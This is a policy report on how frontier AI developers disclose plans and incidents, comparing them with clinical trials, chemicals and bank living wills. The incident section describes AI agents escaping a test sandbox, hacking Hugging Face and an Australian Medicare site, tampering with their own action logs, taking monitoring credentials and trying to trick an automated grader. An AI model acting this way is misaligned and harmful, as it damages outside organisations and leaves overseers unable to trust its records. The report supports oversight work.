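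The companies also choose who evaluates them, and in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the team. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, also evaluates Anthropic. The two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture seems to be a clear example of this.

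Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But bank inspectors have a legal right to be there, and they report in confidence to an agency that can act on what they find. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and the announced terms mention publishing findings but not reporting to a government. If METR saw a training plan that alarmed it and Anthropic redacted the details, METR could say publicly that it was worried, but it would apparently have no agency to show the plan to.

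## What have AI companies' disclosures revealed and missed so far?

AI companies publish more about what their released models can do than about how they made them. In 2026 they were often slow to report what their unreleased models had done. Researchers have scored the companies' openness, but a series of break-ins by AI agents has shown how much those scores can miss. This evidence doesn't show whether telling an overseer about plans in advance would have prevented any harm.

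### Scores for openness and safety

A team led from Stanford has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could disclose about its flagship model. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, its abilities and risks, and how people use it.

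The companies' average transparency score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five.

These figures probably exaggerate the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised its indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and added companies that scored badly. In 2024, every company wrote its own report for the index, often including previously unpublished information. In 2025, only seven did, and the Stanford team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

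But some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how many operations (6 × 10²³) and how much energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it disclosed neither. Training data and computing power are among the things companies disclose least about. An outsider who doesn't know the size of a company's last training run can't check whether the company kept to its roadmap.

The index measures how much a company publishes, not whether anyone uses the information to hold it to account. A company could earn credit for disclosing an alarming test result and then release the model anyway. Wan and colleagues also found that companies often described their tests in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

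*Silent Updates* (2026) scores nine companies only on how openly they disclose changes to their models after release. They averaged 44 percent of the available points, with OpenAI highest at 62 percent and Meta lowest. The most consistent problem, which the total scores don't show, was that many of the companies lacked the same specific safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices as well as openness. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts in AI and its governance assigned the grades, using evidence the institute gathered up to June 3. The evidence included company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that only five companies answered. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

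Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies that graded well on openness didn't always grade well on safety. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

Some of the indicators for information sharing have little to do with oversight, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

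OpenAI's grades show that this assumption can hide safety incidents. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers. About a week before the evidence cutoff, an OpenAI team had seen AI agents accessing the internet when they weren't supposed to. The experts could not have known, because OpenAI didn't disclose this until August.

### The training-data summaries that nobody could grade

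Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, following a template from the European Commission. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a framework for grading these summaries, based partly on software quality standards.

By March 2026, reviewers had found only five data summaries to grade, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, and the one for Apertus, a model from Swiss AI, got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, hadn't published any. Some companies had written a paragraph or two about their data in other documents, far less than the template asks for.

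Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can produce a good summary, rich companies can too. This answers complaints about the work involved but not about competition, because open-source developers give much of their work away and have less to lose from disclosure.

The Commission couldn't enforce the duty until August 2026, which probably explains much of the silence. The study came too early to show whether the Commission's first requests to these companies made a difference. Even a perfect summary would mainly help copyright owners, privacy regulators and researchers, and it would describe the data used to train a finished model, not what the developer plans to train next.

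### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

The best-known incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. The agents escaped their isolated environment through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

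Other cases came to light over the next two months. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had hacked a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

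The table shows how long each step took. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected | When the public found out, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 8–13 | Alert on July 19, cause established July 20 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were; July 21 from OpenAI |
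| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 from the Australian government |
| OpenAI and DSEwiki | — | — | — | September 4 from outside researchers; OpenAI acknowledged it the next day |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | — | — | July 30 from Anthropic |

In all three OpenAI cases, someone other than the company told the public first. Anthropic announced its own breaches, though only after the Hugging Face attack had made headlines. It is hard to say whether its July 30 announcement was prompt without knowing when it found the breaches and when it warned the three organisations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Meta also reported real-world hacking by a model in testing.

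OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it worked out what had happened, and told the public a day later. But it had taken OpenAI a week after the attack ended to realise that its own agents were responsible. On July 17, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

It had already missed several warnings, as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out:

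- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed some of its weaknesses.
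- On July 7, the hacking tests resumed. The next day agents set up a new message board and began the activity that led to the attack.

OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw on July 6, one day after finding the damage. Software companies have long-established customs for reporting such flaws to each other, but there was no similar custom for telling an overseer that a company's agents were getting out of their test environment.

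The Medicare case was slower at every stage. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it, for a total of 84. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If Australia had required notice within five days of discovery, the government would have heard by August 17, more than three weeks earlier. That would still have been 60 days after the breach, because a reporting deadline doesn't shorten the time a company takes to notice one.

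The government was slow as well. OpenAI had sent its warning to a public mailbox that officials checked once a day, and they first read it about 36 hours later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days. Officials had initially marked the incident as low-impact, which contributed to the delay. A company that wants to warn a government needs to know whom to tell, and the officials who get the warning need to recognise that it matters.

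### What the companies left out

OpenAI's accounts became fuller over time. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack the day after it found the cause, and alerted other companies early to what such models could do. But it left out the warnings in May and June, which it described in its technical report more than a month later.

The first statement was also wrong about the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that they had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts from the agents and found that the agents could already produce the answers. The reviewers found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring system worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they hadn't earned. Locking up the answers therefore wouldn't have stopped them. Without the outside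 review, the public might still believe OpenAI's original explanation.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only the period from July 7 to 13, so they didn't assess its decisions to let the tests continue in June or to restart them in July. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

The agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions, and they obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools. Disclosures about a model depend on the developer's records of what the model did, so if a model can alter those records, a company may unknowingly tell an overseer something false.

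After the wiki incident, OpenAI promised rules for reporting this sort of misbehaviour, and it published them on September 16 with six example cases. The Medicare breach wasn't among them, although OpenAI had emailed the Australian agency six days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, while the six examples came from faster tracks.

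There is a good argument for slow disclosure, since announcing a weakness before the owner has fixed it could invite more attacks. Australian officials also wanted to control the timing. The official leading the agency's response wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. But slow disclosure also means the public hears last about cases in which a model has affected someone outside the company.

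### What happened after the disclosures

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its records for other cases, which uncovered the Medicare breach. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The search covered around 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At the hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't reported it.

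Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even if it had only partial information. OpenAI was also reviewing tests back to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, which is reassuring only if it searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did.

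Governments responded mostly with investigations. Fifteen American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Australia set up a taskforce, began considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. The European Commission sent questions, and California later sued. Nearly all of these actions concerned what had already happened, though new reporting rules could bring earlier warnings of future incidents.

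OpenAI also paused some of its work on new models after the attack and delayed the release of its next one, Astra. It is hard to know how much disclosure contributed to these decisions. The agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems too, so the company might have paused anyway once it understood what they had done.

In another case, OpenAI had paused internal use of a model without any public pressure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff with early access to a model built for long tasks saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company withdrew access, developed new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. The public learned of this on July 20, after OpenAI had decided to restore access, so the disclosure gave outsiders useful information about how such models fail but came too late for them to comment on the decision.

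### Would advance notice have prevented any of this?

OpenAI reported some incidents late and described others incompletely, but the record doesn't show that an overseer with a copy of the company's plans would have stopped them.

In a plan for the Hugging Face test, OpenAI would have stated that it intended to measure its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off. A good overseer might have asked for outside experts to attack that environment first. The experts might have found a way out, or missed the flaw as OpenAI had. The plan for the Medicare test would have seemed harmless, because the agent's task was to look up public information about health spending.

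Reports of problems as they happened look more valuable. If an overseer had heard on July 5, three days before the new escape began, that agents had taken over part of the test environment, it could have asked OpenAI to keep the tests switched off until someone understood why. According to CNA, a bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill might have covered some of these early signs.

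Even then, the right people at the company would have had to understand the problem. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July. They therefore couldn't have explained the danger to an outsider, but they could have passed on the alerts for the outsider to judge.

No study appears to isolate the effect of disclosure on AI oversight. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher for transparency than those that hadn't. But companies chose whether to sign, and the more open ones may have been more willing to. The comparison also measures how much companies publish, not whether regulators made better decisions or fewer accidents happened.

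Such a study would be difficult to do well. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, serious incidents are fairly rare, and many of the new laws apply to all of these companies at once. Comparing the number of incidents before and after a law takes effect could mislead, because better reporting reveals more of them. OpenAI's search found cases from months earlier, so a simple count would make the company seem more dangerous when it began searching more thoroughly.

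A researcher could partly solve this problem by measuring how long it takes to discover an incident, and then to report it, before and after a reporting rule takes effect. Companies would have to publish these dates for every incident. The comparison would show whether the rule made companies report sooner, but not whether the earlier reports prevented any harm.

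## What happened when other industries had to disclose their plans?

Some other industries have had to disclose their plans for years, so there is more evidence about what disclosure achieves. In the United States, medical researchers declare what a clinical trial will measure, chemical companies describe a new substance before they make it, and the largest banks explain how they could go bankrupt without causing a wider crisis. The bank plans had the clearest effect, because regulators read them closely and could penalize banks for bad ones. Trial registration seems to have helped a little. The chemical notices gave officials an early chance to act, but the public learned little from them.

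### Clinical trials

Researchers can make a useless drug look effective without inventing any data. Suppose they measure 12 independent outcomes. Under the usual statistical test, a drug that does nothing will appear to help on any one outcome 2.5 percent of the time, so the chance that it appears to help on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26 percent. If the researchers can choose the trial's main, or "primary", outcome after seeing the data, they can pick that one. Registration is meant to stop this by making them name the primary outcome in a public register in advance.

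The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease from before and after that date, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8 percent) did. One trial in each group found harm, and the rest found no significant effect.

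Another finding suggests that registration contributed. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. Without a declared primary outcome, the researchers might have presented those results as the main finding, and the later trials would have looked much more like the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. About 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival. Industry gave money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more favorable results, not fewer. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become directly involved in running most of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused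 the change.

The timing of registration is a bigger problem for using the study as evidence for disclosing plans. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was in the register before its results were published, even if the trial had already started when it was added. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when there was no register to use. Registering midway could still have stopped researchers from picking a favourable outcome at the end, but the study doesn't show how many trials were registered before the researchers had seen any data.

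Broader studies found much smaller differences. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) looked at 1,122 trials from every field of medicine, published in December 2012. Of the registered trials, 52 percent reported positive findings, compared with 61 percent of the others. After adjusting for size, funding and other differences, they estimated that registered trials were 13 percent less likely to report a positive finding, which they described as little evidence of a difference. Only about a fifth of the 1,122 trials were registered in advance. The estimate for those trials was the same, but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

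*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) made a fairer comparison, between trials of similar treatments. Trials that hadn't been registered in advance tended to show larger benefits, but again the difference could have been chance. An earlier study of cancer drugs, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, found that registered trials were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug. Together, these results suggest that registration has a modest effect at best. Most of the fall from 57 to 8 percent probably had other causes.

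One reason for the modest effect is that many researchers ignored the rules. A group of leading journals decided to publish trials that began recruiting in or after July 2005 only if the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. The World Health Organization also backed registration, which then rose enormously, according to Dechartres and colleagues. Yet only 52 percent of the 133 trials in their sample that began in or after July 2005 had been registered in advance. Compliance may have improved since. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers 362 trials in gastroenterology and liver journals from 2017 to 2021, the figure was 69 percent.

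Another reason is that few people compared finished trials with their plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They found discrepancies in 58, although all five journals had publicly endorsed the reporting standard that these trials broke. Together, the 67 trials correctly reported only 76 percent of their planned primary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

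Goldacre and colleagues needed only one to seven hours to check each trial, because a registered plan lists specific outcomes that a reader can look for in the results. They didn't penalise researchers for changing their minds, and counted a new outcome as correctly reported if the paper openly declared it as new. AI companies often object that their plans change too quickly to share, and a similar rule could let them change their plans as long as they declared the changes.

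American law also requires many researchers to post their clinical trial results, generally within a year of finishing the main measurements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). But BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that almost 19 years after Congress passed the law, 29.6 percent of the trials it covered had no results in the register.

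In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report trial results. According to TranspariMED, which tracks this reporting, most of the institutions had probably never heard from the FDA about the duty before. The most recent formal noncompliance letters went to two companies, in October (Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). These rules cover results rather than plans, but they show that a large fine has little effect if companies don't expect to pay it.

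### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical. It must describe the production process, how much it expects to make, what people will use the chemical for and how they might be exposed to it, and submit any test data it has. This notice is more like a development roadmap than a trial registration is, because it describes a commercial product that the company hasn't started making.

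Early notice gave the agency some influence. By 2006 its reviews had led to action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 of the roughly 40,000 new chemicals it had reviewed, or about 9 percent, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The EPA had much less success with chemicals already on the market. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when its reviews began in 1979. To demand tests, it first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that people were likely to be exposed to a lot of it. Reviewing a chemical before production spared officials much of that work, and the company had less to lose by changing its plans.

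The notices had serious gaps, though. The law didn't require companies to test a new chemical before submitting a notice, and they seldom did so voluntarily. So EPA scientists had to predict whether the chemical was toxic by comparing its structure with those of similar, tested chemicals. The agency thought these predictions were more likely to raise false alarms than to miss a danger, but it based that view on limited checks.

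Companies could also change their plans after the review. A company might tell the EPA that it would make ten tonnes of a chemical a year for use in factories, then make a thousand tonnes and put it in floor cleaner. It had to notify the agency again only if the EPA had issued a special rule on new uses of that chemical, which it did for a small percentage of chemicals.

EPA officials told the GAO that about 95 percent of the notices contained some information the company claimed was confidential. A notice counted even if the claim covered a single detail, so the figure doesn't show how much of the information was secret. The EPA didn't have the staff to challenge many claims, so companies had little reason to limit them. State officials wanted the toxicity data to plan for accidents at chemical plants, but the law generally prevented the EPA from giving them anything a company had marked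 confidential.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. Previously, a company could start production when the 90 days ran out unless the EPA had acted to stop it. Now the EPA must decide on each new chemical before production can begin. Companies must justify many of their confidentiality claims when they make them, and the EPA must check a share of the claims. Most protection ends after ten years unless the company renews it. The EPA can also share confidential information with state governments that agree to protect it, much as the GAO had suggested.

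The reform was more lenient about plans. A company doesn't have to justify keeping its production volumes or a chemical's specific uses confidential, and it can withhold the chemical's exact identity until it first offers the chemical for sale. Congress wanted more openness about chemicals but evidently still thought companies had good reasons to hide their commercial plans from competitors.

The EPA has not kept up with its new duty to decide on every chemical. Congressional auditors reported in 2023 that since 2017 the agency had typically finished fewer than one in ten of its reviews within 90 days. A slow review could let a dangerous chemical onto the market under the old law, but now it keeps harmless chemicals off the market, including some that might replace more dangerous ones. A regulator that can refuse permission therefore also needs enough experts to finish its reviews on time.

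### Banks' living wills

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banks to submit plans for their own bankruptcy, known as resolution plans or living wills. The plans were meant to show that the banks could "fail in an orderly way under bankruptcy at no cost to taxpayers", as the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) put it (Gruenberg, 2016, in *Determinations and Feedback on Resolution Plans*). Each plan has a public summary and a longer confidential part for the FDIC and the Federal Reserve.

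In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They had never jointly rejected a plan before, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Judgment on 2015 Domestic First Wave Resolution Plans* (2016). The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) explains that the banks had until October 1 to correct the problems. If a bank did not, the agencies could make it hold more capital or restrict its growth, and after two more years they could make it sell parts of its business.

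Expert readers didn't always agree. The FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan but the Federal Reserve did not, and the reverse happened with Morgan Stanley's. Both banks still had to fix weaknesses, but they avoided the threat of sanctions because the law requires the two agencies to act together.

All five banks sent in new material by the deadline. In December the agencies accepted four of the revised plans and rejected Wells Fargo's. The agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it had fixed the remaining problems, which it did the following spring. Large banks also simplified their networks of subsidiaries and arranged for cash to reach the important ones in a crisis. Other rules introduced after 2008 encouraged the same changes, so the living wills were not the only cause. But the regulators had told each bank what to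 fix and by when, and most of them did it within six months.

The public couldn't check most of this. The GAO warned in 2016 that so much secrecy could "undermine public and market confidence in resolution plans", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*. By then the regulators had partly addressed the problem by publishing their letters to the banks, so readers could learn what they thought was wrong with a plan without seeing the plan itself. In October they also released the public sections of the banks' new submissions, according to A&O Shearman's *US Federal Banking Agencies Release Public Sections of Resolution Plans* (2016).

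The system worked much less well in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The original rule covered banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets, but Congress raised the threshold in 2018. As a result, the bank's parent company, with about $210 billion, didn't have to file a living will. The bank itself had sent the FDIC a separate plan only three months before it collapsed. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day. The run was far faster than most bank planning had allowed for, and the government guaranteed all the deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit.

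Credit Suisse had done much more planning. It had filed living wills in the United States for years, and the Swiss regulator had approved its emergency plan to protect its essential Swiss business. When the bank was close to failing that same month, the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to UBS instead of winding it up. They could still have used the preparations if the sale had fallen through. But the bank's plan couldn't commit the government to let the bank fail during a wider panic. Regulators can spend years improving a plan for a rare disaster without finding out whether anyone will follow it.

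### How AI development differs

AI developers could copy the most useful feature of trial registration, its fixed format. Before training starts, a company could list the tests it will run for dangerous abilities, their dates, and the scores at which it would add safeguards or stop. An outsider could then compare the list with what the company did, probably in a few hours. If the company changed a test halfway through, it would have to say so. A similar list would have let outsiders check OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern.

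But medical researchers can count the deaths and heart attacks they are trying to prevent, and chemists have standard tests for many kinds of poison. AI developers have no agreed way to measure how close a model is to helping someone cause a catastrophe. Under the European code each company defines its own risk tiers, so two companies could fill in the same form and mean different things. The living wills had a similar problem, since nobody can observe how safely a healthy bank would fail. Regulators dealt with it by publishing a common framework for judging the plans and then arguing with each bank about the details.

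That approach suits an industry with few companies. The EPA struggled partly because companies were introducing more than 700 new chemicals a year. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 AI companies to exceed the thresholds in its proposed reporting rule, so a small expert staff could read every plan closely. But with so few companies, officials couldn't hide one company's plans in an industry average, because readers would easily guess whose they were.

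AI also changes faster than the things these older rules cover. A chemical stays the same after a company notifies the EPA about it, even if the company makes more of it, but a developer can keep retraining a model until its abilities are quite different. The banks whose plans were rejected had filed them in July 2015 and waited more than nine months for an answer. If the hypothetical developer filed its plan in January and waited as long, it would hear back in October, two months after its staff had started using the model. An AI regulator would need to answer within weeks and hear promptly about major changes, which the old chemical law didn't require.

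Theft is also a greater danger for AI developers. A competitor gains something from knowing which disease a drug company is studying, but it would still have to develop a drug and run its own trials. It could use a new AI training method almost immediately. The older disclosure systems partly address the risk of theft by giving regulators more detail than the public. The public sees a short entry for a clinical trial, while the FDA gets the full protocol of a new drug's trial in confidence and has 30 days to stop it from starting. An AI developer could likewise publish its planned safety tests and send the size and purpose of the training run only to a regulator.

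The FDA can refuse a drug trial, but no American agency has the power to refuse an AI training plan. If Congress created one that did, it would have to decide whether a developer could start training when the agency missed its deadline for reviewing the plan. Until 2016, chemical law let companies go ahead in that situation, but now they have to wait. Applied to AI, the current rule could delay training for months, while the developer's reserved machines stood idle or did other work. The developer would prefer the old rule, and so might any agency that doubted it could hire enough people to read the plans.

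## How could outsiders check plans without making them public?

A company can publish rough figures, report the details privately to a regulator, or use cryptography to prove later what it had planned. Each method hides something from competitors, but a dishonest company could get around any one of them. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, has instead proposed that companies publish nearly all of their research.

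### Summaries, delays and private reports

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies should disclose about models they use for AI research and other sensitive internal work. The proposed disclosures also cover models that customers can use, so a company couldn't avoid them by releasing a model to customers. The paper sorts the information into four categories and suggests how to reduce the risks of disclosing each.

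| Category | Examples | Danger of disclosing it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores; share of internal computing that goes to these models | Rivals learn of a new training run early, or speed up their own research | Normalised figures, a short delay, or a private report |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction | Rivals learn how the company works; bad publicity | A general public summary, with details for trusted outsiders |
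| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; attempts to defeat them | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade them | A redacted public version, with secure file transfer to reviewers |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access | Embarrassment, which may discourage a company from looking for problems | A general public summary and confidential reviews |

Most of this information describes existing models, but plans raise the same worries, and the same remedies could work for them. Publishing only a summary leaves out detail, and delaying publication leaves the public less time to respond. If the invented developer published its January plan after its November launch, the public couldn't influence the plan. The developer should also set the publication date in advance, because it can usually find a reason to wait another month.

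Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. They suggest starting with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards does it apply to them?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review?

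They acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify the answers without access to the models. But they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record as evidence against them. That seems optimistic, since outside reviewers had to correct OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack.

### What an index reveals and hides

A company that doesn't want to reveal how much computing it uses internally could publish a normalised figure, which shows only how the amount has changed. For example, if a developer set its internal computing use in the first quarter of 2027 at 100 and reported 150 for the second, outsiders would know that use had risen by 50% but not how much computing that was.

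Readers learn that the company's internal chip use rose by half in three months. At that pace it would grow about fivefold in a year (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), so an overseer would have good reason to ask what the chips were being used for. But readers can't tell whether the company went from 2,000 chips to 3,000 or from 200,000 to 300,000, or whether it used them to train a new model or to test an old one for safety.

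The index hides less from anyone who already knows one of the real numbers. If a supplier knows that the company used 40,000 chips internally in the first quarter, it can use the index to work out that the company used 60,000 in the second. This is a real limitation because some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals.

A rising index can also mislead. The developer might have used 20,000 of its 100,000 chips internally in the first quarter and 30,000 of 200,000 in the second. The index would rise from 100 to 150 while the internal share fell from 20 percent to 15, because most of the new chips went to customers. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting the share of internal computing that goes to the models in question, averaged over the month before publication. A company could lower this figure by holding back research that month, so a quarterly average would be harder to manipulate.

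Neither number measures efficiency. If better software lets each chip do twice as much research, an index of 150 represents three times the original amount of research.

To make the index part of a roadmap, the company would have to add a forecast, such as a value of 300 by the fourth quarter. A regulator with the real figures could check the company's calculation of past values and ask what it assumed in the forecast. The forecast might still alarm competitors into speeding up. Where that is a danger, Charnock and colleagues would have the company report privately instead.

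### Proving later what the plan was

A cryptographic commitment works rather like a sealed envelope that everyone can see but nobody can open without the company's help. The invented developer could use one as follows:

1. On January 15, the company saves its plan as a file. It writes that the training run will use 10²⁷ operations, start on April 1 and last 120 days, and it lists the safety tests it will carry out.
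2. It generates a long random number and adds it to the end of the file.
3. It puts the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string.
4. It publishes the string, known as a hash, and keeps the plan and the random number secret.
5. In November, it gives both to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published string, the auditor has the January plan.

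*IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the formula as c = Hash(m‖r), where m is the message, r is the random number, ‖ joins them end to end, and c is the string the company publishes. A good scheme has two properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls hiding (c reveals nothing about m) and binding (nobody can feasibly find a second message that fits the same c).

The random number stops people from guessing the plan. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies commitments to AI training, explains that without one, an auditor could confirm a guess about the hidden content by computing its hash. A plan with a fixed format would be easy to guess. With 365 possible start dates and 20 plausible sizes for the run, a rival would need to try only 7,300 versions, which a laptop could do in under a second. A random number of 256 bits (ones and zeros) has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to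 try.

Early commitment schemes would have been clumsy for a long plan. According to *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment*, a scheme by Blum needed a separate string for every bit of the message, but later schemes could commit to a long message with a single short string.

Anthropic already publishes hashes of software flaws that its models have found but that it can't yet describe publicly. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and Anthropic considered it irresponsible to give details. Its public list includes a "date committed" for each flaw, but this date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or published the hash, so outsiders can be sure only that the text existed by the time the hash appeared in public. A company committing to a training plan should therefore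 publish the hash somewhere it can't later edit, or send it to several outsiders at once.

Anthropic said that it had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. If it had committed to its schedule over the summer by publishing a hash of it, it could later have shown the schedule to an auditor, who could have checked it against the hash and confirmed that the run was originally scheduled for November.

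But a matching hash doesn't prove that the plan was complete or that the company meant to follow it. The company could have left out a second training run or given its engineers a different plan. An auditor would have to compare the plan with budgets, chip orders and internal messages to find out.

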